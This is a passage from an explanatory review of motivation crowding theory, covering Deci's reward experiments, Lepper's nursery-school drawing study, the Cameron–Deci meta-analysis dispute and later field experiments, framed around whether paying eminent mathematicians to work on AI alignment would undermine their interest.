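# Motivation crowding theory and whether payment undermines scientists' intrinsic interest

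## What does it mean for payment to crowd out interest?

Motivation crowding theory is the claim by some psychologists and economists that paying people for something they already want to do can weaken their own reasons for doing it, sometimes so much that they do less than they did unpaid. Researchers have tested the idea on volunteers, schoolchildren, office workers and taxpayers. Scientists are another obvious case, since many would say they chose the work for love of the subject. In *Motivation crowding-out*, Pénin (2012) reviewed the theory with scientists in mind. He warned that performance pay may have a hidden drawback because researchers have many motives besides salary, but he offered propositions to test rather than findings.

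This question matters in practice because some people want to pay eminent mathematicians and scientists to work on AI alignment, which is research on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend (e.g. Colbourn, 2023, *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*). They think humanity's survival may depend on this research and that most of the ablest people would not otherwise do it.

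Suppose a mathematician with a secure university post has been reading about a problem well outside her field, unpaid and at weekends, for some months. A foundation hears of this and offers her money to study the problem properly.

### The basic terms

Her weekend reading comes from intrinsic motivation, which means wanting to do something for its own sake, or because one thinks it is right, without outside reward. The foundation's money is an extrinsic reward, as a prize or public praise would be.

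Psychologists usually define intrinsic motivation more narrowly. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, reserve the term for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable. By their definition, a mathematician who finds a problem dull but works on it because she thinks it valuable has an extrinsic motive, even if she does the work willingly. Economists often want a wider term, since payment might erode a sense of duty as well as enjoyment. Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, use "non-monetary motives" to avoid the confusion. The wider sense suits scientists better, because curiosity and conviction are hard to separate in someone who has spent years on a question.

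If the offer makes the mathematician less interested in the problem, it has crowded out her intrinsic motivation. Crowding in occurs if the offer makes her more interested, perhaps because she takes it as a sign that people trust her judgement. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, attribute the difference to whether a person sees the intervention as controlling, which lowers her motivation, or supportive, which raises it.

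Payment can crowd out interest only if the person already has some, and Ryan and Deci limit their account of undermining to activities that already interest the person. A mathematician who had never thought about a problem could not lose interest in it by taking money, which matters a good deal for any plan to recruit people from other fields. However, payment might conceivably stop an interest from forming.

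The idea has two origins. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would erode the values that lead people to donate it. He had little evidence, and the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, in their reviews of the book, could not see why a higher price would fail to bring in more blood. At about the same time, the psychologist Edward Deci was running the first reward experiments. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) point out in *Beyond Reinforcement* that those experiments concerned what people do after a reward stops, and that Deci made no claim about how hard they work while it lasts. The two groups of writers did not cite each other. The economist Bruno Frey later brought the idea into economics and extended it to any outside intervention, including fines and rules, and to crowding in, where an intervention strengthens motivation. The survey *Theory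 and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out* still describes the two traditions as difficult to reconcile.

### Why output can rise all the same

People tend to do more of something when they are paid more for it. This price effect can completely hide crowding out.

Suppose the mathematician works on the problem for five hours a week unpaid, and the foundation's money would add twenty more if it left her own interest alone. She ends up working twenty-two hours instead of twenty-five. Payment has crowded out three hours' worth of interest, but she still spends more than four times as long on the problem as before. Now suppose the payment is a token that would add only one hour, and that being paid at all does the same damage to her interest. She then works three hours, which is less than she did unpaid.

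Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, count both cases as crowding out, because in both the total effect of the money is smaller than its direct effect. Only the token payment produces what they call strong crowding out, where the activity declines. They also cite experiments in which crowding out was larger among people whose nonfinancial motives were stronger to begin with. If the same is true in research, crowding out would be largest among the most devoted scientists.

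One experiment in their survey shows output and motivation moving in opposite directions. Irlenbusch and Ruchala let 192 German students contribute to a common project. A student who cared only about her own earnings would have contributed 25 units, but the average without any bonus was 37. When the experimenters added a large bonus for the highest contributor, the selfish optimum rose to 50 and the average contribution to 53. Contributions rose by 16 units, while the part that self-interest cannot explain fell from 12 units to about 3. The evidence is indirect because it depends on calculating what a selfish player would do, and generosity in a laboratory game differs considerably from interest in a mathematical problem.

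A better way to separate lost interest from the price effect is to remove the payment and see how people work afterwards. Huffman and Bognanno did this with 39 people whom a marketing agency had hired, at $18 an hour, to sign up visitors at a street festival for a mobile-payment service. For one hour only, 20 of the workers also earned $5 per sign-up. During that hour they brought in about 80 percent more sign-ups than the other 19. An hour later the two groups were level, and in the last two hours the workers who had received the bonus brought in 75 and then 67 percent fewer. Based on the reported averages, both groups finished the afternoon with about 12 sign-ups per worker, so the bonus seems to have made very little difference to the total.

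The workers who had received the bonus did not report more tiredness than the others, which counts against the obvious rival explanation. Some said their motivation had dropped, though a minority said it had risen. The experiment was small, and the two groups were posted at different ends of the street, but it shows why a good result during the paid period cannot rule out crowding out. *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior* (Gneezy, Meier and Rey-Biel, 2011) raises the same concern about paying a child to learn to read, since the child may learn but then not care to read for pleasure.

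### Four effects that are easy to confuse

The question of whether money "works" on the mathematician combines at least four questions, and evidence on one is often little help in answering the others.

One is whether she enjoys the problem less, which is the effect on interest. Psychologists usually test this with the free-choice measure, which is the time a person spends on a task when no reward is offered and other activities are available. If people who were rewarded for an interesting task then freely return to it less than people who never were, psychologists call this an undermining effect. For the mathematician, the test would be whether she works on the problem less on free Saturdays after the contract ends than similar mathematicians who were never paid. The other common method is to ask people how interesting they find the task.

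Losing interest in the work is different from doing less or worse work. The effort effect is the change in what the same people produce when their pay changes. Measuring it requires records of the same researchers under different pay and, in science, some judgement of quality as well as a count of papers. Bad work under high pay need not mean lost interest. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes mention three experiments by Ariely and colleagues in which large incentives lowered performance, apparently because they over-excited people. A mathematician might likewise want the answer as much as ever but do worse work because the reward over-excited her.

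*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) shows why it matters to keep such measures separate. Its main analysis pools 178 correlations from 29 samples of contributors to open-source software and similar projects, treating enjoyment, money and the work contributed as separate variables. It finds no sign that money crowds out enjoyment. This is some evidence against the theory, but a correlation across people cannot show how payment changed any one person's enjoyment. If firms tend to hire the keenest volunteers, pay and enjoyment will be correlated even if every volunteer enjoys the work a little less once hired.

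That possibility is an example of the selection effect, the change in who applies, accepts or stays when pay changes. Suppose the foundation raises its offer tenfold and next year's fellows care less about the problem than this year's. This could happen even if no individual's interest changed. To test for a selection effect, researchers would want to know who applied and who accepted at different levels of pay, preferably assigned at random, and how committed those people were before they heard about the money.

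If the mathematician spends an unpaid year on a strange problem, her colleagues can tell that she thinks it matters. If she is paid five million dollars for that year, they may suspect she is doing it for the money. This change in what an act says about a person's motives once others know it is paid is called the image effect. It could lead her to decline the offer because of what her colleagues would say, even if she is as curious as ever. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes make the same point about presents: economists know that cash lets recipients choose what suits them best, yet few give it to their friends. Good evidence for the effect would come from asking colleagues to judge the same decision with and without knowledge of the fee, or from seeing whether researchers choose differently when the fee is secret.

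Anecdotes usually mix several of these effects. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes open with one from the economist Thomas Schelling, who was a young staffer in the Executive Office of the President in the early 1950s. Friday meetings there often ran late and resumed on Saturday morning, and nobody objected, because everyone felt important. After the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, the Saturday meetings almost disappeared. Perhaps the money spoiled the feeling of importance, or perhaps turning up no longer proved anybody's devotion. Or perhaps the people who called the meetings didn't want to pay the overtime, in which case the story illustrates the price effect on the employer's side rather than crowding out.

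### What the money is for

A mathematician receives a salary whether or not she proves anything that month. Contingent payment depends on doing a task, finishing it or doing it well, as with a fee per theorem or a bonus for a solution. Crowding theory predicts that contingent payment will crowd out more interest, because people more readily experience it as controlling. As an illustration, Frey and Jegen report that all the parents they asked gave their children pocket money as a lump sum rather than paying them per chore. They suspect parents sense that paying per chore could teach a child to do nothing for free, but they admit that their sample was small and unrepresentative.

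Real offers can fall between the two. Colbourn suggests paying a mathematician something like $5 million for a year's time and effort, regardless of results. This resembles a salary, but the mathematician would get it only for working on the one problem the funder cares about, so the payment is still contingent on doing the task.

It also matters whether the money is hers to keep or must be spent on staff, equipment and time for research. Scientists appear to value personal pay much more than research money. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates a model in which moving an average researcher's salary from the 10th to the 90th percentile raises her utility (how well off she is by her own judgment) by roughly 60 percent. A similar increase in guaranteed research funding raises it by only a few percentage points. So a foundation that wants to tempt the mathematician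 would do better to offer her a generous salary than a grant that is equally generous relative to other grants.

A bigger grant doesn't necessarily move researchers to a new subject either. According to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), researchers with larger grants put more into expanding their existing projects, at the expense of new directions. Evidence about grants is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a personal fee, and vice versa.

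### Why a refusal proves little

Suppose the mathematician turns the foundation down. It is tempting to conclude that the money put her off, but she may have much plainer reasons. Colbourn himself lists two: such people have other interests, and they have invested their careers in other fields. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, gives some idea of how heavy that investment is. Using data from the US National Institutes of Health, he found that getting a scientist to move even to a marginally different topic takes a substantial amount of funding, because switching is costly. A mathematician who declines for that reason has lost no motivation. The offer was too low for what it asked of her, and a higher one might succeed. (An acceptance would prove no more, since she could take the money, work hard all year and never look at the problem again.)

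We can count her refusal as evidence of crowding out only if we know how she, or people like her, would have answered the same request with less money attached, or none. Frey and Jegen describe a 1993 Swiss survey that made such a comparison. When residents were asked whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, 50.8 percent said yes. When they were asked again, with compensation of 2,500 to 7,500 francs per person per year, 24.6 percent said yes, and the size of the sum made no significant difference. Switching costs cannot explain that gap, because the repository was the same in both questions. The survey doesn't show why people changed their answers. Payment may have displaced a sense of civic duty, or residents may have taken the money as a hint that the site was more dangerous than they had thought.

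## What did the first reward experiments find?

Psychologists tested for crowding out more directly than a survey allows. They gave people an interesting task, paid some of them for it, and observed what everyone did after the payments stopped.

In the 1960s most experimental psychologists were behaviourists, who explained behaviour by the rewards and punishments that follow it. They had repeatedly shown that a reward increases a behaviour while the reward lasts, and they expected the behaviour to gradually return to its old level afterwards. This didn't explain curiosity and play well, because people and animals explore without being rewarded. Ryan and colleagues mention studies from around 1950 in which rewards disrupted activities that primates did for their own sake. Deci, then a graduate student, suspected that rewards had the same effect on people, so that if he paid them for an interesting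 activity and then stopped, they would do it less than before he started.

### Paying students to solve puzzles

Deci's *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971) reports three experiments. The first used the Soma cube, a puzzle whose seven pieces fit together into a cube and many other shapes. Twenty-four students each came for three sessions, at least a day apart, and tried to copy shapes from drawings.

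Twelve of the students never received or expected any money. The other twelve worked unpaid in the first session, but in the second Deci offered them $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third he told them that he had only enough money to pay them for one session.

In the middle of every session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, pretending to fetch more materials. He said the student could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else. An observer secretly timed how long the student spent on the puzzles. This was the original free-choice measure, and most later experimenters have used some version of it.

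During the break in the second session, the paid students spent much more time on the puzzles than they had in the first. In the third session they spent less time than in the first. Deci tested his prediction by comparing how much each group's time changed from the first session to the third. Lavorata (2013), in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, reports that the paid group's time fell by 77.6 seconds relative to the other group's, about a sixth of the eight-minute break.

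With only twelve students in each group, two or three restless people could produce much of a gap that size. The result was marginally significant, which means that it narrowly missed the usual standard. (By that standard, chance alone should produce so large a difference less than one time in twenty.)

Another problem, which Calder and Staw (1973) pointed out in *The Interaction of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, is that Deci had not reported how many puzzles the students solved. If the paid students worked harder in the second session, they may have been bored with puzzles by the third. Boredom could last from one day to another, though tiredness seems unlikely to. The paid students had also just learned that their pay was over, and they could have been annoyed about that while still liking puzzles.

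The students' own ratings are harder to dismiss. Deci asked them how interesting and enjoyable they found the task, and their answers did not differ between the two groups or from one session to the next. As Calder and Staw complained, he did not comment on the mismatch. If the money had made the puzzle less fun, at least some of the students should have noticed, though the ratings may have been too crude to pick up a small change.

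Popular accounts tend to make the experiment sound simpler and stronger than it was. *Self-Determined* (McCally, 2010), a magazine article from the University of Rochester, where Deci taught, describes a single session after which the paid students were significantly more likely to pick up the magazines. Ryan and colleagues are much more critical, even though Ryan worked with Deci for decades. They think a paper with such small samples and shaky findings would very likely not get published today, and that it mattered for its method and ideas.

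### Headlines and praise

Deci ran his second experiment at a college newspaper, where two teams of four students wrote headlines on shifts that never overlapped. Both teams thought the experimenter was a supervisor, and he secretly recorded how long they spent on each headline. After four ordinary weeks, he began paying one team 50 cents a headline. Three weeks later, he told them the funds had run out. He kept timing both teams for another three weeks, and for two weeks of the next semester.

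The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the team that had lost its pay hardly improved. The formerly paid students also tended to miss more shifts. Deci took both results as signs of reduced interest.

The headline-writing experiment is the only one of the three that resembles a job, but it is also the weakest. Half of the unpaid team dropped out, which left two people. If those two were the quickest writers, the team's average would have improved without any change in anybody's motivation. Speed is also a strange measure of interest, since someone who loves writing headlines might well linger over them. Calder and Staw dealt with the experiment in a footnote and counted it as evidence for neither side.

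Deci's third experiment, with another 24 students, was almost the same as the first, but he replaced the money with praise. He told students who solved a puzzle that they had done very well and that many others had failed to complete it. He told those who failed that the puzzle was very hard and that they had been making good progress.

This time the reward was praise, and the students who received it kept spending about as much of their free time on the puzzles as before, while the others spent less as the sessions went on. In his abstract, Deci wrote that intrinsic motivation "tended to increase" with praise, but as Ryan and colleagues describe the results, it rose only relative to the other group. The groups had also differed before the praise began, and arts students seem to have reacted differently from technical students.

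*Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* drew on a total of 56 undergraduates. From this paper alone, we could conclude, without much confidence, that money might reduce interest and that praise probably doesn't.

The following year, Deci improved the design by assigning students at random to different rewards and measuring how much free time they spent on the puzzles at the end of a single session, so that initial differences between the groups mattered less. Students paid per puzzle again spent less of their free time on the puzzles than unpaid students. Students paid $2 just for taking part did not differ significantly from an unpaid group.

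That second result is the most relevant to salaries, but Calder and Staw objected that failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Deci had also compared the $2 group with students from a separate experiment run by a different person. In his new evidence, praise appeared to help men but not women, and its overall effect was not statistically significant.

### Children who liked to draw

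Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a more convincing experiment in 1973. They worked with children aged 40 to 64 months at a nursery school on the Stanford campus, using an activity the children already enjoyed, drawing with magic markers.

The experimenters assigned the children at random to three groups. They promised one group a "Good Player Award", with a gold star and a red ribbon, for drawing. They gave the second group the same award after drawing, without mentioning it beforehand. The third group drew and got no award. Days later, the experimenters put the markers out again during free play, with no awards on offer, and watched from behind a one-way mirror.

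The children who had drawn for a promised award now spent 8.6 percent of their free time drawing. The figure was 16.7 percent for the children who had received nothing, according to Lavorata, and about 18 percent for those who had received a surprise award. Compared with observations from before the experiment, the children with the promised award had lost interest, while the other two groups showed no significant change.

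The surprise group makes this experiment much better than Deci's first one. Those children drew the same sort of pictures and took home the same ribbon, so getting a prize cannot by itself have caused the drop. Disappointment that the prizes had stopped should have affected the surprise group too, and tiredness from drawing would not have lasted several days. The drop seems to have happened because the children in the first group knew about the award while they were drawing.

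Still, the experiment involved fewer than 70 children, mostly white and middle-class, at one school. Psychologists have since run more than a hundred further experiments, so the small sample is less of a problem, but it is harder to generalize from markers and puzzles to a career. Except at the newspaper, the participants spent at most a few sessions on the activity, and the rewards were a few dollars or a ribbon. The students had no particular stake in the Soma cube, whereas a mathematician may have cared about a problem for twenty years. Her interest might be much sturdier than theirs, or she might resent outside control much more because the work is such a large part of her life. We can't tell which from these experiments. Most scientists also go on being paid, unlike these participants, whose rewards stopped.

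### Two explanations

Lepper and his colleagues called their explanation overjustification. It comes from self-perception theory, the idea that people often infer their own attitudes much as they would a stranger's, from what they do and in what circumstances. If we see a child drawing for no reward, we assume that she likes drawing, but we are less sure if she is drawing to win a ribbon, because the ribbon would be reason enough. On this account, the child reasons about herself in the same way. She had been drawing because she liked it, but the ribbon is a more obvious reason, so she concludes that she was drawing for the ribbon. The next time there is no ribbon, she sees less reason to draw.

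This should happen only if she is thinking about the reward. Ross reported in 1975 that even an expected reward does not reduce children's interest if it isn't prominent to them.

Deci's explanation was cognitive evaluation theory, which he later developed further with Ryan. He started from the psychologist Richard de Charms's distinction between feeling like the origin of one's own actions and feeling like a pawn moved by others. Deci thought that people enjoy an activity partly because they feel they have chosen it and partly because they feel they are good at it. A reward can affect both feelings. Its controlling side lowers a student's interest by making him feel that he is solving the puzzle because somebody is paying him to, while its informational side raises his interest by showing him that he is doing well. The overall effect depends on which side he notices more.

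Deci sees a dollar for each puzzle as mostly controlling and sincere praise as mostly informational. McCally quotes Deci's later remark that when people say money motivates, they really mean "that money controls".

Overjustification and cognitive evaluation theory differ about what goes wrong. In overjustification, the child draws a conclusion about her own motives that may be mistaken. In cognitive evaluation theory, she loses the sense that the activity was her own idea, which was something she got from doing it. This difference could matter for a scientist who receives a large amount of personal pay. If overjustification is right, the money does harm because it is such an obvious reason for doing the work. If Deci is right, a funder might avoid much of the damage by letting the scientist choose what she does and by making the money a sign of respect for her ability.

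### Which explanation fits better?

The drawing experiment doesn't settle which account is right, although Lepper and his colleagues designed it to test overjustification. Both accounts imply that a promised award will do harm and a surprise award will not, because a child who doesn't know about an award can't be drawing to get it or feel controlled by it.

Praise is a better test of the two theories. Overjustification can explain why unexpected praise does no damage, but it can't easily explain why praise would make people more interested. If anything, a student who starts working for compliments has another outside reason to do the puzzle. Cognitive evaluation theory implies that interest will increase, as long as the praise tells people that they are competent. Deci's own results on praise were too weak to prove much, but Ryan and colleagues describe a stronger experiment from 1983, in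 which Ryan, Mims and Koestner gave either informational or controlling praise. Only the informational praise increased people's interest, which is hard to explain if praise is just another reward.

Experiments that rewarded people simply for taking part gave conflicting results. Deci expected payment for turning up to be harmless because it does not control how people go about the puzzle, and his $2 experiment was consistent with that. As counterevidence, Calder and Staw cited a 1971 experiment by Kruglanski, Friedman and Zeevi, who offered some children an interesting tour of a laboratory if they would take part in a study. Those children enjoyed the tasks less than children who were not offered the tour, and did worse on measures of recall and creativity. They were also somewhat less willing to volunteer again, though that difference was only marginally significant.

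The tour didn't depend on doing well, so Calder and Staw took the result as evidence against Deci. But psychologists now separate rewards for being present from rewards for working on a task. The children may have felt that they were doing the tasks to earn the tour, in which case cognitive evaluation theory would also predict a loss of interest. That depends on how they understood the offer, which is hard to tell from a summary of the experiment.

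In most of Deci's experiments, the students received their money at the very end, after the free-choice period. In one of his 1972 results, students paid for their puzzles just before that period spent more time on the puzzles. Both accounts would suggest that their interest should fall, since the money should have been even more prominent once they had it. Deci's explanation was that they felt overpaid and carried on to even things up. That is possible, but he seems to have thought of it after seeing the result. His explanation also raises doubts about the free-choice measure, which can't distinguish a student who keeps working out of obligation from one who is fascinated by the puzzle.

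Calder and Staw suggested a third possibility, that people react to the offer itself. A child might take the promise of a ribbon as a bribe, or as a sign that adults don't expect anyone to enjoy drawing without a prize. Some Swiss residents may have read the nuclear waste compensation similarly. The idea explains the nursery-school results about as well as the other two accounts, because the children who got the surprise award never received an offer.

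In a much later experiment, from 2008, Warneken and Tomasello studied toddlers who were 20 months old on average and nearly always helped when an adult dropped something or could not reach it. When a toddler helped, the adult responded differently depending on the group, giving the first group a cube that worked a jingling toy, thanking the second warmly, and not responding to the third. The toddlers who had received cubes later helped less than those in the other two groups.

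A child of 20 months seems unlikely to look back on her behaviour and conclude that she was helping for the sake of the cube. So the experiment is some evidence against overjustification, at least as the only explanation. Thanking the children did no harm, which fits Deci's theory. But the toddlers may not have felt controlled either. They may have learned to expect a cube for helping, and lost patience when the cubes stopped coming.

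## Has the undermining effect held up in later tests?

The early experiments were too small to show how reliable the drop in interest was. Psychologists later ran enough experiments to combine them in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Three of these, published between 1988 and 1995, supported the undermining effect. Judy Cameron and David Pierce reached the opposite conclusion in a fourth, published in 1994, which started a long dispute.

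### Two counts of the same experiments

Cameron and Pierce found that rewards in general had no effect on how people spent their free time, and led them to describe the task slightly more favorably. They concluded that teachers had no reason to avoid incentive systems and recommended abandoning Deci's cognitive evaluation theory. In 1996 Cameron and Robert Eisenberger regrouped the same studies and wrote that the undermining effect was largely a myth.

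Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) replied with *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, which covered a larger set of 128 experiments. In 101 of them, experimenters used a free-choice measure, and in 84 they asked people how interesting or enjoyable the task was.

To compare such different experiments, both teams used an effect size called *d*, which is the rewarded group's average minus the unrewarded group's average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people within each group differ from one another). A negative *d* means that the rewarded people showed less interest. If *d* is −0.36, about 64 percent of unrewarded people would spend more free time on the task than the average rewarded person, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

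The table gives both teams' averages. Numbers in italics are not statistically significant, and the number of experiments, where given, is in brackets.

| Reward | Free choice: Deci and colleagues | Free choice: Cameron, Pierce and Eisenberger | Stated interest: Deci and colleagues | Stated interest: Cameron, Pierce and Eisenberger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.33 (21) | 0.38 | 0.31 (21) | 0.39 |
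| Unexpected prize or money | *0.01* (9) | *no effect* | *0.05* (5) | *no effect* |
| Expected prize or money | −0.36 (92) | −0.25 | −0.07 (69) | *no effect* |
| – for turning up | *−0.14* (7) | *0.10* | *0.21* (5) | *−0.01* |
| – for working on the task | −0.40 (55) | −0.29 | −0.15 (35) | *0.08* |
| – for finishing it | −0.36 (20) | *−0.12* | −0.17 (13) | *−0.05* |
| – for doing it well | −0.28 (32) | *−0.13* | *−0.01* (29) | 0.19 |

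Cameron and Pierce agreed with Deci and colleagues on more than their conclusions suggest. Both teams found that people spend less free time on a task after receiving money or a prize they had expected, that surprise rewards have no effect, and that praise raises interest. Cameron and Pierce got an overall effect close to zero partly because they averaged praise with money and prizes, which lower interest. Deci and colleagues also got roughly zero (0.04) for self-reported interest when they combined every kind of reward.

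The main disagreement was about paying for results. Eisenberger and Cameron thought that a reward reduces intrinsic interest when it doesn't depend on how well a person works, because she learns that she can't control whether she gets it and becomes helpless. If so, paying people to finish a task or do it well should be harmless or even helpful, and the averages in their own meta-analysis fit this prediction. In the larger meta-analysis, however, both kinds of payment reduced the time people spent on the task when they were free to choose what to do.

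### Why the averages differed

The most important choice was whether to include boring tasks. Cameron and Pierce combined interesting and dull tasks, while Deci and colleagues left the dull ones out of their main analysis. Leaving them out suits a test of crowding out, which requires some initial interest, but it makes the larger count a poor guide to the effects of rewards in general. Some experimenters had included a dull task because they expected rewards to affect it differently, and several found a difference, which is hidden when the two conditions are averaged.

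The teams also chose different comparison groups. In one experiment that Cameron and Pierce used, every group received money, so there was no unpaid group for comparison. In another, they compared children who got a prize and praise with children who got neither, so the praise could have hidden any undermining effect of the prize. The teams also classified some rewards differently. Students in one study got a reward if they worked on a Soma puzzle for at least eight minutes, and Cameron and Pierce coded this as a reward that did not depend on the task.

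Finally, Cameron and Pierce excluded about 20 percent of the results as outliers, meaning results too far from the rest to average with them. Deci and colleagues excluded about 4 percent. They also added experiments that Cameron and Pierce had missed, including 20 from unpublished dissertations.

The result also depended on which studies Deci and colleagues included. For stated interest after payment for finishing a task, they dropped two experiments and found an average effect of −0.17. With both included, the average was −0.03, or about zero. One of the two was a 1975 experiment in which Kruglanski and colleagues found that money greatly increased interest in a coin-flipping game, where winning money is part of the game, and reduced interest in an activity where it isn't. Deci and colleagues had a reason for treating the coin game as unusual, but their finding is fragile because it depends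 on removing two of fifteen studies.

Both sides had a theory to defend, and the replies were bad-tempered. When three sets of critics attacked the 1994 paper, Cameron and Pierce answered, in a reply subtitled "Protests and Accusations Do Not Alter the Results", that none of them had reanalysed the data. The 1999 count was a response to that challenge. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, denied accusing anyone of deliberate bias but maintained that errors had made the earlier conclusions invalid. Cameron replied that the negative effects were "a limited phenomenon". The argument has not fully ended, and Shaw and Gupta (2015), in *Let the evidence speak again!*, still call the erosion of intrinsic motivation a myth.

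### How much the averages can tell us

Even if we accept the larger count, expected rewards clearly changed what people did but changed what they said very little, reducing free-choice time by 0.36 standard deviations and stated interest by only 0.07. Part of the gap may come from missing data. When a paper did not give enough information to calculate an effect, the team recorded it as zero, which they did for 26 of 121 results on stated interest but only 8 of 150 on free choice. These zeros could not account for most of a fivefold difference, though.

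The free-choice measure and self-reported interest are also only loosely related. Their correlation averaged 0.35 across 17 experiments that reported it, where 1 would mean they always moved together. A mathematician who took a month off after a paid fellowship would score the same on the free-choice measure as one who had lost her curiosity.

The largest effect in the count was for people who could have earned more by performing better. Across seven experiments, their free-choice time was 0.80 standard deviations below that of people who received neither money nor feedback on their performance. But people who receive a reduced payment also learn that they did badly. In three experiments where the unpaid group was told the same thing, payment made no difference. Three experiments are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that being told one did badly causes much of the effect.

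Payments for simply turning up are the most like a salary, but the evidence on them is limited. Their average effect on free choice was −0.14, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.39 to 0.11. So a salary might reduce interest almost as much as paying people to work on the task does, or it might increase interest slightly. Calder and Staw's objection to Deci's $2 experiment also applies to the pooled result.

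The experiments also don't show what months of payment would do. Deci and colleagues found only two studies that rewarded people over several sessions and had an unrewarded comparison group, with nine rewarded participants in total. They found that the effect on children was at least as large more than a week after the reward (−0.53) as immediately after it (−0.40). They had no comparable evidence for adults, and tangible rewards reduced college students' free-choice time less than children's.

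The most serious doubt concerns small samples. Economists Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce reviewed over 100 tests of how pay affects enjoyable tasks and found that a typical group had only 15 people. With two groups of that size, a difference must be at least about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were −0.36 standard deviations, only about one experiment in six would detect it, and those that did would exaggerate it. If journals mostly published the experiments that detected an effect, the average published effect would be too large.

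Deci and colleagues checked for selective publication by comparing published experiments with dissertations, and found no significant difference. It is therefore unlikely that selective publication created the whole effect, but 20 dissertation experiments were too few to rule out a moderate exaggeration of its size.

### Lost interest or disappointment?

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also complained that none of the tests they reviewed reported all three relevant measures: how long people worked, how much they produced, and how quickly they produced it. These measures can disagree. For example, someone who spends less time on puzzles but solves just as many has become more productive, even though they worked less.

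This is a good objection to claims about performance but a weaker one to claims about interest. Nobody needs the puzzles solved in a free-choice period, so psychologists want to know how long people choose to spend on them. In one experiment that recorded both time and the number of attempts, the two correlated at 0.94.

In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce ran their own test, recruiting people to taste and rate cookies. The tasters had volunteered for no reward except more cookies, so they presumably liked the task, and they did not know they were in an academic study. Esteves-Sorenson described the results in an interview with Madrian, in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*.

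At the start of the first session, the experimenters told one randomly chosen group that they would earn 75 cents for each cookie they rated. At the start of the second session, they told the same people that the payments had ended. A second group never received money. A third group knew from the beginning that it would be paid only for the first session.

While the payments lasted, the first group rated 62 percent more cookies than the unpaid group and worked 29 percent faster. After the payments stopped, they still rated slightly more cookies and worked faster, whereas crowding theory implies that they should have done worse than the unpaid group. They spent a little less time on the task, but that difference was not statistically significant. Pay also did not harm performance in the group that knew what to expect.

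The only sign of harm was that people who unexpectedly lost their pay seemed to give sloppier ratings. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce suspect this was due to disappointment, since people who expect money and don't get it may lose morale or retaliate, even if they like the task as much as before. Disappointment could also explain the result of Deci's first experiment, though it fits the nursery-school result less well.

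The cookie experiment is better evidence about performance than about interest. The second session was still an organized tasting, unlike a few minutes alone with a puzzle and a pile of magazines. Eating cookies is also such a simple pleasure that a 75-cent payment may not reduce it, whereas interest in a hard problem might be easier to undermine. However, *Strong intrinsic motivation* (Dessi and Rustichini, 2015) found that interest in challenging tasks that test a person's ability could be strong enough to withstand payment.

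Huffman and Bognanno dealt with disappointment more directly in their street-festival experiment. When they introduced the $5 bonus, they told the workers it would last one hour and that there would be no others that day. These workers' output still fell behind the other group's, but only from the second hour after the bonus, when disappointment should already have been fading.

Only about 19 of the workers who had received the bonus answered a survey a few days later. Roughly ten of them (53 percent) said the bonus had made the later work less fun, and about seven (35 percent) said it had made it more fun. The later drop in output was especially large among conscientious workers, while extraverts showed the opposite tendency. That could matter for scientists, many of whom are conscientious, but Huffman and Bognanno rightly call this analysis exploratory because the groups were small.

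Even when workers know a bonus will end, the next hour can still feel dull by comparison. Huffman and Bognanno also mention that workers may have had a rough idea of how many sign-ups they owed the company. The bonus would then have helped them reach that number sooner and relax afterward, without weakening their sense of obligation. Both groups ended the day with about the same total, which fits this explanation.

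Crowding out can also appear when one kind of pay replaces another. Benndorf, Rau and Sölch (2019), in *Gender differences in motivational crowding out of work performance*, paid people for each unit of work and then switched them to a one-time payment. Performance dropped significantly because some of the men greatly reduced their effort. Men who had never been paid by the unit did not show this drop. The result suggests that a fixed salary may motivate people less, at least for a while, once they are used to bonuses.

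The interpretation of such a drop depends heavily on how long it lasts. In *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Postreward Task Engagement*, Goswami and Urminsky (2017) had people choose repeatedly between an effortful task and something more relaxing, and paid them for the task only during the middle rounds. People chose the task less often just after the payments stopped, but they soon returned to at least their original level. Goswami and Urminsky concluded that people wanted a break. The dip was smaller when the task was easier, as one would expect if people were resting. It was also smaller when the payment was larger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money destroys interest.

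Most experiments with adults measured interest in a single free-choice period right after the payment, which would have caught only the dip. The delayed tests with children are the main evidence that the loss can last longer. It is therefore fairly well established that people often do less of an interesting task soon after an expected reward ends. It is much less certain whether adults enjoy the task less or stay away from it for long.

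### Performance while the money lasts

A funder may care more about how well the mathematician works during her contract than about what she does after it. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples, totalling over 200,000 people, from schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better (correlations between 0.21 and 0.45), even when they also had incentives.

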